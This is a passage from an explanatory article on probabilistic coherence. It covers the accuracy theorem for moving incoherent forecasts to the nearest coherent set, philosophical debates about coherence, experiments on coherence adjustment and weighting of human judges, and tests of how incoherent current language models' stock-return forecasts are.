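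## Why the nearest coherent set is more accurate overall

In the running example, adjustment changes the answers for "A wins", "B wins" and "A or B wins" from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 to about 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667. To check whether the new answers are better, we can add up the squared errors for each possible result. If A wins, the correct answers are 1, 0 and 1, so the original answers are off by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and their squared errors add up to 0.5.

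| Result | Total squared error before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.0133 |
| B wins | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.0133 |
| Neither wins | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.0133 |

The total squared error falls whoever wins, so we know before the election that the adjusted answers will be more accurate overall. The drop of 0.0133 is the square of 0.115, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of answers. For any list of events, moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved.

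### The proof

Let x be the original answers, p the nearest coherent set and v the outcome that occurs, each written as a list of numbers. The total squared error of the original answers is |x − v|², the squared distance from x to v. Since x − v = (x − p) + (p − v), expanding the square gives

|x − v|² = |x − p|² + |p − v|² + 2(x − p)·(p − v),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the last term is zero or positive, the error of x exceeds the error of p by at least |x − p|², which is what we want to prove.

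Suppose instead that the last term is negative. The outcome v belongs to the coherent region and the region is convex, so every point on the straight line from p to v is coherent. A small step of size t along this line leads to a point whose squared distance from x is

|x − p|² + 2t(x − p)·(p − v) + t²|v − p|².

When t is small enough, the negative middle term outweighs the last one, because t² shrinks faster than t. This coherent point would then be nearer to x than p is, which contradicts the choice of p as the nearest coherent point.

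The points x, p and v form a triangle whose angle at p is at least a right angle. In the election example it is exactly a right angle, because the correction is perpendicular to the flat triangle of coherent sets, so by Pythagoras' theorem the gain equals the squared distance from x to p. If the angle is obtuse, the gain is larger. For example, the weather answers of 0.7 for rain, 0.6 for cold and 0.2 for both move to 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233. This lowers the total error by 0.0033, the squared distance, in three of the four outcomes, and by 0.07 if the day is dry and warm.

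Predd and colleagues prove that no alternative to a coherent set is at least as accurate in every outcome. This is because someone who holds coherent credences expects them to have a lower error than any alternative, whereas an alternative that did at least as well in every outcome would have an expected error at least as low. Changing a coherent set may therefore improve its accuracy in some outcomes, but will reduce it in at least one.

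The nearest coherent set is often one of several that beat the original answers. In an example from Predd and colleagues, event E cannot happen without F, but a forecaster gives 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F. The nearest coherent answers are 0.75 for both, which lower the total error by 0.48 if F happens without E and by 0.08 otherwise. Answers of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F also beat the original ones in every case, lowering the error by 0.735 if F happens without E and by 0.035 otherwise. Their gain is much larger in the first case, but their worst-case gain is smaller than that of the nearest coherent answers.

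Switching to the nearest coherent set, p, gives the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy. Suppose that p gives the true chances of the events. The average gain from switching from x to any other set f is then |x − p|² − |f − p|², which is at most |x − p|². A guaranteed gain can't be higher than the average gain, so the squared distance |x − p|² is the most accuracy that the forecaster could have been certain to gain.

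### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the total squared error. If A wins, the estimate for A falls from 0.5 to 0.433, and its squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.321. The other two estimates improve by enough to make up for it. If B wins, the estimate for B gets worse, and if neither wins, the estimate for "A or B" gets worse. Someone who only cares about A's chances therefore has no guarantee that the adjustment will help.

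The gain may also be tiny. For three answers related in this way, it is a third of the squared residual, so a residual of 0.02 instead of 0.2 would reduce the gain from 0.0133 to 0.00013. Better information usually reduces error far more. A forecaster who knew enough to answer 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 would have a total error of 0.06 if A won.

Coherent answers can also be badly wrong. Answers of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.97 are coherent, but if A wins, their total error is 1.86, nearly four times the error of the original incoherent answers. The theorem compares a set of answers only with its own adjusted version, so it doesn't imply that a more coherent forecaster is more accurate than a less coherent one.

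Calibration and resolution don't both have to improve. If the probabilities of E and F change from 0.95 and 0.55 to 0.75 each, and F happens without E, calibration improves but resolution gets worse, because the true statement and the false one now have the same probability.

### Matching the distance to the score

A scoring rule is proper if it rewards people for reporting their actual credences. Squared error is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. De Finetti studied the link between coherence and accuracy for squared error, and Predd and colleagues extended this work to every continuous proper rule, including those with infinite penalties.

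Each rule has its own distance. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for answering x when the event happens and s(0, x) the penalty when it does not. The matching distance from an answer x to a coherent value p is

p[s(1, x) − s(1, p)] + (1 − p)[s(0, x) − s(0, p)],

added up over the events. This is the extra penalty to expect from answering x when the true chance is p. For squared error it works out to (p − x)², and for the logarithmic score to binary KL divergence with the coherent values first. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* states the general result: adjustment with the matching distance improves the score by at least that distance in every outcome.

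The guarantee can fail if the distance does not match the scoring rule. In the running example, the coherent set nearest in Euclidean distance has a logarithmic penalty of 2.429 if B wins, compared with 2.408 for the original answers. Adjusting with KL divergence, which matches the logarithmic score, gives 0.427, 0.242 and 0.668, and lowers the penalty by 0.029 whoever wins.

The mismatch between Euclidean distance and the logarithmic penalty is more serious near 0. If an AI gives probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.3 for "A or B", where A and B can't both win, Euclidean adjustment changes them to 0.4, 0 and 0.4. When B wins, this adjustment lowers the total squared error from 1.70 to 1.52, but raises the logarithmic penalty from 5.8 to infinity because B was given probability 0. The adjustment that matches the logarithmic penalty keeps B at about 0.013.

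Minimizing the largest single change, which equals the arbitrage profit, does not guarantee better overall accuracy. When the model also gave a 0.4 probability of rain on election day, that probability could rise to 0.467 without increasing the largest change. If the day turns out dry, that rise adds 0.058 to the squared error, more than four times the reduction from the other corrections. Arbitrage profit can still measure incoherence, but researchers who want more accurate probabilities need another way to choose the adjusted set.

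KL divergence with the answers first has a different justification. Suppose each answer is the share of independent trials in which an event occurred. Hess and Levine prove that the nearest coherent set by this measure, with each event weighted by its number of trials, makes the observed counts most probable. This justification could apply when researchers estimate each answer by asking a model the same question many times, provided the probabilities behind the replies are coherent. Under that assumption, the nearest coherent set is a best estimate, but the result doesn't guarantee greater accuracy in every outcome.

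### When the assumptions fail

Everything so far assumes that the table of outcomes is right. Suppose the district actually elects two members, so A and B can both win. The original answers are then coherent, because they imply a probability of 0.2 that both win. A researcher who believed there was only one seat would still adjust them, and if both candidates won, the adjustment would raise the total squared error from 0.90 to 1.02.

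The model may also understand a question differently from the researcher. In an election with a runoff, for example, the model might take the questions about A and B to be about leading the first round, and the question about "A or B" to be about winning the seat. If A leads the first round and a third candidate wins the runoff, the correct answers to the questions as the model understood them are 1, 0 and 0. Adjustment would raise the error on those questions from 0.70 to 0.82. The guarantee would still hold for the questions the researcher meant to ask, because it depends only on the numbers and the outcomes. But the distance would no longer measure a conflict among the model's credences, because the model's answers were about different things.

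Adding up the squared errors treats every event as equally important. If the error for A counts ten times as much as the others and A wins, ordinary adjustment raises the weighted total from 2.75 to 3.38. Using the same weights to measure distance restores the guarantee of a lower total. The adjusted answers become 0.490, 0.205 and 0.695, and the weighted total falls by 0.019 in every outcome.

The same issue arises when researchers give more weight to more reliable answers, as Lindley and colleagues did. When the answer for "A or B" had half the typical error of the others, the nearest coherent set was 0.411 for A, 0.211 for B and 0.622 for "A or B". If A wins, this set's unweighted error is 0.534, worse than the original 0.500. The set may still be the best estimate on average if the reliability judgment is right, but it won't necessarily improve an unweighted score.

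The proof requires straight lines between coherent sets to stay inside the coherent region, which can fail when some of the probabilities are conditional. The meteorologist from earlier gave 0.4 for rain on the first day, 0.8 for rain on the second if the first is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both days. The nearest coherent set was 0.347, 0.776 and 0.269. If the first day is wet and the second dry, moving to that set raises the total squared error from 1.04 to 1.10.

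The problem is again that the distance doesn't match the scoring. A scorer would normally ignore the conditional answer if the first day is dry, so the distance should weight any change to that answer by the probability that the first day is wet. Minimizing this weighted distance gives about 0.353, 0.739 and 0.261, which lowers the total by about 0.007 in every weather outcome.

### Accuracy as an argument for coherence

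Philosophers use the theorem to argue that credences should be coherent. A Dutch book shows that incoherence can cost money, but someone who never bets might not care. Joyce argues that incoherent credences are defective as beliefs, because some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every possible case. A person can work this out without new evidence.

The argument depends on how we measure closeness to the truth. Suppose we roll a fair die and measure the error of each credence by its unsquared distance from the truth, which is 1 for the face that comes up and 0 for the others. A credence of 1/6 in each face then gives a total error of 10/6 whichever face comes up, while a credence of 0 in every face gives a total error of only 1, even though one of the faces must come up. Unsquared distance therefore rates logically contradictory credences as more accurate than the obviously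 correct ones, which gives Joyce a further reason to reject this measure.

Instead of requiring the measure to be proper, Joyce assumes that it rewards moving all credences closer to the truth, and that no rival does at least as well as a coherent set in every case. He defends the second condition by arguing that someone could have evidence that the true chances are exactly those in the coherent set, so a measure shouldn't rule that set out in advance. If the measure is also finite and continuous, for any list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, every incoherent set has a coherent rival that scores better in every case. Joyce notes that the second condition is strong. A critic who sees nothing special about coherence could reject it, but she would have to say that some coherent credences are unreasonable whatever the evidence.

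The philosopher Aaron Bronfman raised a different objection. Different reasonable measures may lead to different replacements, and a replacement that is better on one measure may be worse on another. In the running example, the set nearest in Euclidean distance does worse on the logarithmic score if B wins. The set nearest in KL divergence beats the original answers on both scores in every outcome, but such a set may not always exist. Joyce replies that in any context a single measure is the right one, even if we don't know which. The problem is smaller in forecasting, where researchers can choose the score before they adjust the answers.

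Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, reject the idea that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good, and argue that the history of science contains many counterexamples to the standard scoring rules. If they are right, the argument for coherence is weaker, but moving to the nearest coherent set still lowers the Brier score. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, extends the argument from finite to infinite sets of credences.

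### Whether less incoherence is better

Joyce's argument counts against every incoherent set, and almost everyone is incoherent to some degree. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel therefore proposed grading credences by their distance from the nearest coherent set. They regard credences nearer to coherence as more rational to that extent, as Babic (2021) explains in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*.

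Moving the answers any part of the way straight toward the nearest coherent set improves accuracy in every outcome. In the running example, moving halfway makes the answers 0.467, 0.267 and 0.633. That gives three quarters of the full gain in accuracy and halves the arbitrage profit, from 6.7 to 3.3 cents. Staffel used this combination of higher accuracy and lower arbitrage profit to explain why less incoherence is better. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks this explanation needs a small change.

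But this result doesn't guarantee that the more coherent of two forecasters will be more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.6 both to an event and to its negation, while another gives 0.1 to the event and 0.95 to its negation. The second forecaster is much closer to coherence, but if the event happens, the second's total squared error is 1.71 and the first's is 0.52.

However, she misses out on less guaranteed accuracy. He could have reduced his error by 0.02 whatever happened, while she could have reduced hers by only 0.00125. This doesn't settle whether her credences are better. Turning down a free $100 seems a worse mistake than turning down a free dollar, even if the person who turns down the $100 ends up richer for other reasons. Someone who finds this convincing for money may accept it for accuracy too, but it is an intuition about how to rank mistakes, and the theorem doesn't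 prove it.

Babic objects that rankings by incoherence can depend on luck. In his example, two people have credences about a coin's chance θ of landing tails. Each person's credences form a curve over θ from 0 to 1, and the area under a coherent curve must be 1. The first person's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has infinite area. The second person's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has area π, so the second person is less incoherent.

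They toss the coin once and update using Bayes' rule, multiplying each curve by the chance of the observed result. If it lands tails, the areas become infinite and π/2, and the ranking stays the same. If it lands heads, the first curve becomes flat with an area of 1, so the first person is now perfectly coherent, while the second person's curve again has an area of π/2. Both updated in the same way, so Babic thinks the result of the toss shouldn't change our view of who is more rational.

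A defender can reply that the update leaves out the last step of Bayes' rule, which rescales the curve to an area of 1. Without that step, even a coherent person becomes incoherent. For example, a flat curve with an area of 1 has an area of 1/2 after either result. Babic anticipates this reply and says he leaves out the rescaling because it would erase the incoherence that the graded measures are meant to compare. He concludes that the only important question is whether rescaling is possible.

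The objection is stronger against treating incoherence distance as a lasting measure of someone's rationality than against using it to describe one set of answers at one time. De Bona and Staffel could also reply that incoherent people need a different rule for updating, and Babic agrees that finding one is an open problem.

### The cost of being coherent

People and machines with limited time also have to consider how much time and effort it takes to become coherent. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that methods of judgment more likely to give accurate answers are often less likely to give coherent ones.

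One of his examples is about judging which of two cities is larger. A simple rule goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable, and picks the winner on the first clue that separates the cities. This rule never contradicts itself, but it ignores all the later clues. A more careful rule gives a point to the better city on each clue and stops only when one city leads by two. Suppose three cities have these scores:

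| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The careful rule ranks A as larger than B after five clues, B as larger than C after four, and C as larger than A after only two, so its judgments form a cycle. Thorstad expects the careful rule to be more accurate in many settings because it uses more information. He makes a similar point about people who switch between methods. Having several methods helps them deal with different problems, but two methods may give conflicting answers to the same question.

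Thorstad explains that this is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem compares finished sets of credences, while his tradeoff is between procedures for producing them. Moving a finished set toward coherence makes it more accurate, but a person who adopts a simpler procedure to avoid contradictions may get worse answers. Thorstad thinks defenders of coherence must then accept that people sometimes ought to be incoherent, insist on coherence even when it makes judgments worse, or explain how to weigh coherence against accuracy.

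Coherence adjustment avoids part of this tradeoff because it doesn't change how the model produces its original probabilities. A researcher can let the model answer each question by whatever method works best, even if the answers contradict each other, and have a computer adjust the probabilities afterward. This is much harder for a person who has to form thousands of connected beliefs and act on them as she goes.

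## What adjustment and weighting did for human judgments

Researchers have used people's incoherence in two ways. Coherence adjustment corrects a single judge's answers, while coherence weighting gives more coherent judges more influence on a group's average. The accuracy theorem guarantees that adjustment lowers a judge's total squared error, so an experiment can only show by how much. Weighting has no such guarantee, so the case for it depends entirely on data.

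### Correcting one judge at a time

In *Probability bootstrapping*, Osherson, Shafir and colleagues (1997) fitted probability distributions to people's incoherent judgments in two subject areas. The fitted probabilities were closer than the original ones to how often the events occurred. In the 2001 study of weather estimates, Osherson and colleagues found that none of the college students gave coherent answers. The nearest coherent sets of estimates were close to the students' own and reliably more accurate.

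Predd and colleagues measured the gain on five collections of forecasts. Each person gave probabilities for ten basic events and 24 combinations, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table gives the average Brier score for the original answers, each person's answers after correction, a simple average across people, and the coherent set nearest to everyone's answers taken together.

| Subject | People | Original | Corrected one by one | Simple average | Pooled and corrected |
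|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting people one by one lowered the score by between 9% and 19%, even though the method uses no information about stocks or basketball. After correction, the business students who judged stocks and the Houston homeowners still scored worse than 0.25, which they would have got by answering 0.5 to everything. In every collection except the stocks, taking a simple average across people helped more than correcting each person. The stock questions drew on thirty basic events instead of ten, so fewer people judged each event, leaving less to average. Pooling and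 correcting together gave the best score in every collection.

Predd and colleagues also measured the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't, which the theorem doesn't cover. Individual correction raised this difference in all five collections, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks. Some of the gain may come from logic rather than knowledge of the subject. People often rate "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone, and correction lowers such answers. Conjunctions come true less often than their parts, so lowering their probabilities would increase the difference even for a judge who knew nothing about stocks.

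### Giving coherent judges more weight

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) developed a way to average the forecasts of experts who are incoherent or who skip questions they don't feel able to judge. Collins and colleagues credit this work with showing that giving more coherent experts more weight improves a group's forecasts of sports and economic events.

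Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tried weighting on a much larger scale, using nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They weighted people by two measures of likely credibility and compared the results with adjustment that treated everyone equally. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate and took about as long to compute. Both methods made the estimates coherent, so the improvement came from the weights.

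Weighting can't remove an error that leaves a person's answers coherent. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, which analyzed a survey of more than 19,000 people, found that partisans gave higher probabilities to their favored candidates. A partisan who gives her candidate a 0.9 chance of winning a state and a combined 0.1 to the others is coherent, so weighting would not reduce her influence. In that survey the biases balanced out, and the group's combined forecast beat both a prediction market and a poll-based forecast.

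### Sixty topics, spaced or grouped

The most informative experiment comes from Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They asked 58 psychology students about 60 topics of general knowledge, with four related statements on each. On the moon landing, for instance, the students gave the probability that each of these was true:

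- Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon (A).
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man on the moon (not A).
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon (B).
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man on the moon (A or B).

Thirty students saw the statements spaced apart. They rated one statement from every topic before returning to any topic for its next statement, and the four statements about each topic came in random order. The other 28 saw the statements grouped, with all four about one topic in a row. Spacing resembles asking a language model related questions in separate sessions, except that a student may remember some of her earlier answers.

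The four statements allow two checks. P(A) and P(not A) should add up to 1, and P(A) and P(B) should add up to P(A or B). Karvetski and colleagues got the best results from the second check alone, because many people answer 0.5 when they have no idea. A student who answers 0.5 to everything passes the first check, so that check alone would give her as much weight as someone who knows the answer. She fails the second, since her answers for A and B imply that "A or B" is certain. Her three answers are 0.289 from the nearest coherent set in Euclidean distance, which lowers her weight.

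Adjusting each student's answers and then weighting them improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. This figure covers both steps, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### Three weighting formulas

Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to separate the effect of weighting from that of adjustment. They first adjusted every student's answers to make them coherent, then compared weighted averages of the adjusted answers with their unweighted average. Any difference was therefore due to the weights.

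They tested three formulas from earlier studies. Let d be a judge's incoherence distance and β a number that the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues gave each judge the weight

e^(−βd),

which depends only on that judge's own distance. Karvetski and colleagues compared each judge with the least coherent one in the group, whose distance is D, and used

((D − d)/D)^β.

The third formula comes from *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019). It ranks the judges from most to least coherent and gives the judge with rank r the weight 1/r. Collins and colleagues raised this weight to the power β too. Tied judges get the average of the ranks they occupy, so three people who tie for first each have rank 2.

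With β at 0, all three formulas give everyone equal weight, and a higher β penalizes incoherence more. As an example, take three judges with distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Their shares of the total weight are:

| Formula | β | Distance 0 | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% |
| Exponential | 10 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Linear | 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
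| Linear | 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Rank | 1 | 54.5% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Rank | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If the judges give event A probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, their ordinary average is 0.63, while the exponential formula with β at 10 gives 0.80. The linear formula always ignores the least coherent judge, even if the judges differ only slightly in coherence, which wastes an opinion in a small group. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula because it responds more predictably to changes in β and can be as mild or severe as the researcher wants.

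### How much the weights helped

Collins and colleagues drew random groups of up to 100 students, allowing the same student to appear more than once, and repeated this 1,000 times. They scored each group by its mean absolute error, the average unsquared distance between its answers and the truth. Simply averaging the answers can't improve this score on questions of fact, because the truth is 0 or 1 and every answer errs in the same direction. If a statement is true and two people answer 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2, and the error of their average answer is 0.3, the same as the average of their errors.

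Weighting lowered the error by as much as 21.4%, with groups of 100 and the rank formula with β at 100, which in effect uses only the judgment of whoever is most coherent on the question. With spaced questions, every formula beat the ordinary average in more than 82% of groups of two and in all groups of eleven or more. With grouped questions, the figure for groups of two was 59%, and groups needed 27 members before weighting always beat the ordinary average. Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so judges.

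Part of the 21.4% gain may come from picking people who give extreme answers, because unsquared error rewards exaggeration. Collins and colleagues note that severe weighting often selects judges who are both coherent and certain. These judges were usually right, but when they were wrong, the group's error was large. Raising β improved average accuracy but slightly reduced the share of groups that benefited.

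Collins and colleagues also tried weighting students on each topic by their average incoherence on the other 59 topics, but this worked much less well. The gains were small and uneven with spaced questions and almost zero with grouped ones. A student's coherence about the moon landing is therefore a useful sign of whether she knows who landed first, but a poor guide to whether she can answer an unrelated question.

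### Why spacing made coherence more informative

Weighting worked better with the questions far apart, even though this makes it harder to stay coherent. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first to walk on the moon will still answer 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for either of them. She doesn't need to remember her earlier answers or know any rule of probability, because correct answers are always coherent with each other.

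If a student who is guessing has just answered 0.6 for Armstrong and 0.3 for Aldrin, she can add them and answer 0.9 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". If that question comes sixty questions later, she has probably forgotten the first two numbers, and her guesses will tend to conflict.

Suppose that 10 people in a group of 50 know the answer, and that all 10 are coherent whether the questions are grouped or spaced apart. If 20 of the other 40 are also coherent when the questions are grouped, only a third of the coherent people know the answer. If spacing cuts those 20 to 4, the share rises to 10 out of 14, or 71%, because spacing makes it harder to be coherent without knowing the answer.

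### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues call this the diagnostic route. Coherence helps a researcher find the people who are right about the moon landing, but it doesn't cause them to be right. In the other route, which they call causal, people reach the right answer by following the rules of probability.

Their example of the causal route is a task about turtle genes, which 2,858 people completed in four experiments. Half of them learned how common each species was and how often each species carried a certain form of a gene. They had to work out how common the gene form was overall, and how likely a carrier was to belong to one of the species. The other half were given the second pair of facts and had to work out the first. Suppose that 30% of turtles belong to species B, and that 80% of B turtles and 20% of the others carry the gene form. Then 24% of all turtles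 are B carriers and 14% are other carriers, so 38% carry it in total. A carrier has a 24/38 chance, about 63%, of belonging to species B. Anyone who combines the given numbers coherently gets the right answer.

On this task, weighting lowered the error by as much as 38.0%. The larger gain is less impressive because the correct answers were the ones that followed from the given numbers by Bayes' theorem, so coherence and accuracy largely measured the same skill. Someone who can apply the theorem to one of these questions can usually apply it to another, which also explains why weights based on other questions worked more consistently here than in general knowledge. When Collins and colleagues weighted people's answers about overall frequencies by their coherence on the conditional questions, or the reverse, accuracy improved in most cases, although these weights were still much weaker than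 weights based on the same answers.

The two routes call for opposite ways of asking questions. If accuracy depends on reasoning correctly from known numbers, researchers should group related questions and make the logical connections obvious, because helping people be coherent also helps them be right. If the aim is to find out who knows a fact, researchers should separate related questions so that people can contradict themselves. Forecasting draws on both routes, because a forecaster needs to know what is driving events and combine that knowledge consistently.

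### When weighting backfires

Weighting by coherence gives influence to anyone whose answers are coherent, including people who are confident and wrong. A student who is sure that Aldrin was first on the moon answers 0, 1 and 1. These answers are perfectly coherent, so no formula that weights by coherence alone can distinguish her from an expert.

Weighting can also favor people who give the same answer to every question. In three of the four turtle experiments, Collins and colleagues found four participants in total who answered 0.50 every time. Those answers satisfy Bayes' theorem in that task, but their average error was about 0.25. With β at 100, the weighting discards most opinions, so a group that happened to include one of these people could end up adopting their answers. Larger groups were more likely to include one. As a result, among people who had received the species frequencies,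 groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25, even though more opinions normally help.

Collins and colleagues recommend choosing questions on which a lazy or ignorant answer is incoherent, as in the second check on the moon statements. Repeating questions could also help, because people who guess are less likely to give the same answer twice. On the turtle task, the best results came from large groups with β at 10 or groups of about 10 to 25 with β at 100.

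### Studies that found no link

Earlier research gave little reason to expect adjustment or weighting to work. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review two of their own studies, from 1988 and 1994, which found no relationship between how coherent people were and how well calibrated they were. The 1988 study also tested a common way to enforce coherence, which is to ask only for simple probabilities and calculate the complex ones from them. The calculated probabilities were no better calibrated than the ones people gave directly.

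To explain this, Wright and colleagues compare incoherent judges to an elastic ruler, which is unreliable because it gives a different length each time. A coherent judge may be like a meter ruler that is really 99 centimeters long, which gives the same wrong length every time. If someone's simple probabilities are all too high, calculating the others from them will spread the error.

Collins and colleagues object that the samples in these studies were too small to detect a moderate link. The 1994 study had 35 participants, so a true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. They also object that the coherence score averaged errors, which could then cancel out. A judge whose probabilities added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next would seem perfectly coherent. The accuracy score squared the errors, so it counted both.

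The 1994 data, in which students forecast matches in the 1989 world snooker championship, give a different result on another measure of accuracy. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) focuses on how many matches each student predicted correctly. More coherent students did better on two of three measures of coherence, with correlations of 0.39. But one of those two measures uses some of the same answers as the accuracy score, so it tends to produce a positive correlation even if people answer at random. The other positive result is sound but comes from a small sample.

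To avoid this problem, Zhu and colleagues measured coherence and accuracy on separate questions. They asked 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts about the flop, the three cards a dealer turns face up in Texas hold'em. Participants estimated how many flops out of 1,000 would have cards of one suit, two suits or three suits. They answered similar questions about ranks and sequences, and equivalent questions about colored balls in an urn. Each set of three estimates should add up to 1,000, and the correct answers are known exactly. For suits they are about 52, 551 and 398, which add up to 1,001 because of rounding.

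People whose estimates on one set of questions came closer to adding up were more accurate on the others. Zhu and colleagues calculated 30 such correlations for each group of players. Of these, 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and none was significantly negative. All the poker and urn questions concerned draws of three items from the same 52, so one ability could help with all of them. The sixty topics of general knowledge that Collins and colleagues used have much less in common, which may explain why they got weak results from weights based on other questions.

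Poker knowledge doesn't seem to explain the link, since the link appeared among novices and people did no worse with the unfamiliar urn than with cards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that intelligence or motivation makes some people both more coherent and more accurate. Research on superforecasters, the top 2% of participants in a series of forecasting tournaments, fits this idea. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that they did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and students on tests of coherent reasoning. But the tests used textbook problems about diseases and intercepted messages, so they didn't measure whether the superforecasters' own forecasts were coherent.

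Zhu and colleagues also examined a survey of 125 economists about prostate cancer, which found a correlation of −0.06 between coherence and accuracy. They simulated the survey with a model in which people judge probabilities by imagining a limited number of cases, and those who imagine more cases are both more coherent and more accurate. The model predicted a correlation of only 0.086, which a survey of that size would detect about 21% of the time. The economists' result is therefore weak evidence against a link between coherence and accuracy, but the simulation isn't evidence for one, because the model assumes it.

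Even on this model, people can be more accurate without being more coherent. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with more expertise gave more accurate estimates but were no more coherent. Training may have corrected their sense of how common a condition is without making their separate judgments steadier. Weighting those doctors by coherence would not have given the experts more influence than their less experienced colleagues.

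## How incoherent current language models are

Coherence adjustment and weighting can only help with language models if the models' answers are incoherent. Current models do give incoherent answers, but the amount of incoherence varies enormously between models and between tests. In the widest comparison, Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on forecasts of stock returns.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

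Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each, they gave a model the stock's last sixty daily returns but not its name. Returns were measured in units of their own standard deviation, so a return of 1 was a fairly large rise for that stock. Cutting this scale at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. Choosing one, two or three of these ranges gives 14 possible events, such as "a small rise" or "anything but a large fall". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

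The score is the arbitrage profit, or largest-change distance. In the earlier Dutch book example, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for either one, so a bettor was guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The probabilities in this example equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the model had been given sixty past returns. The model seems to have counted the returns in each range and got at least one count wrong, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. If so, the contradiction came from a counting error rather than from conflicting views about the stock.

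GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest average profit, at 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. A model would have a distance of 0.002 if it gave each of the four ranges a probability of 0.252, for a total of 1.008, and a distance of 0.199 if it gave each range about 0.45, for a total of about 1.8.

The thirteen models in between included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so several newer models were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B on this test. Some of them may have been trained on the actual returns, because their training data extends past the test period. But this can't explain their incoherence, since a model that had memorized the returns could answer every question with 0 or 1 and be perfectly coherent.

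Even GPT-OSS-120B's small score is far too large to come from rounding. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar could tell the two models apart by arbitrage profit in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, but by Brier score in only 32.

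### What moved the score for GPT-OSS-120B

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions and the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Questions that linked two stocks or two days made it less coherent. When they added 16 questions about how both stocks would do on the same day, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the original test. Part of this increase could come from the longer list. But in the eight-question comparison described earlier, the more closely linked lists scored higher, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

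Asking about a more distant future had a similar effect. The profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 when the questions were about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead.

The other experiments kept the 14 original events and changed only the prompt or the way of asking:

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then apply judgment | Much higher |
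| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, up to about ten times |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

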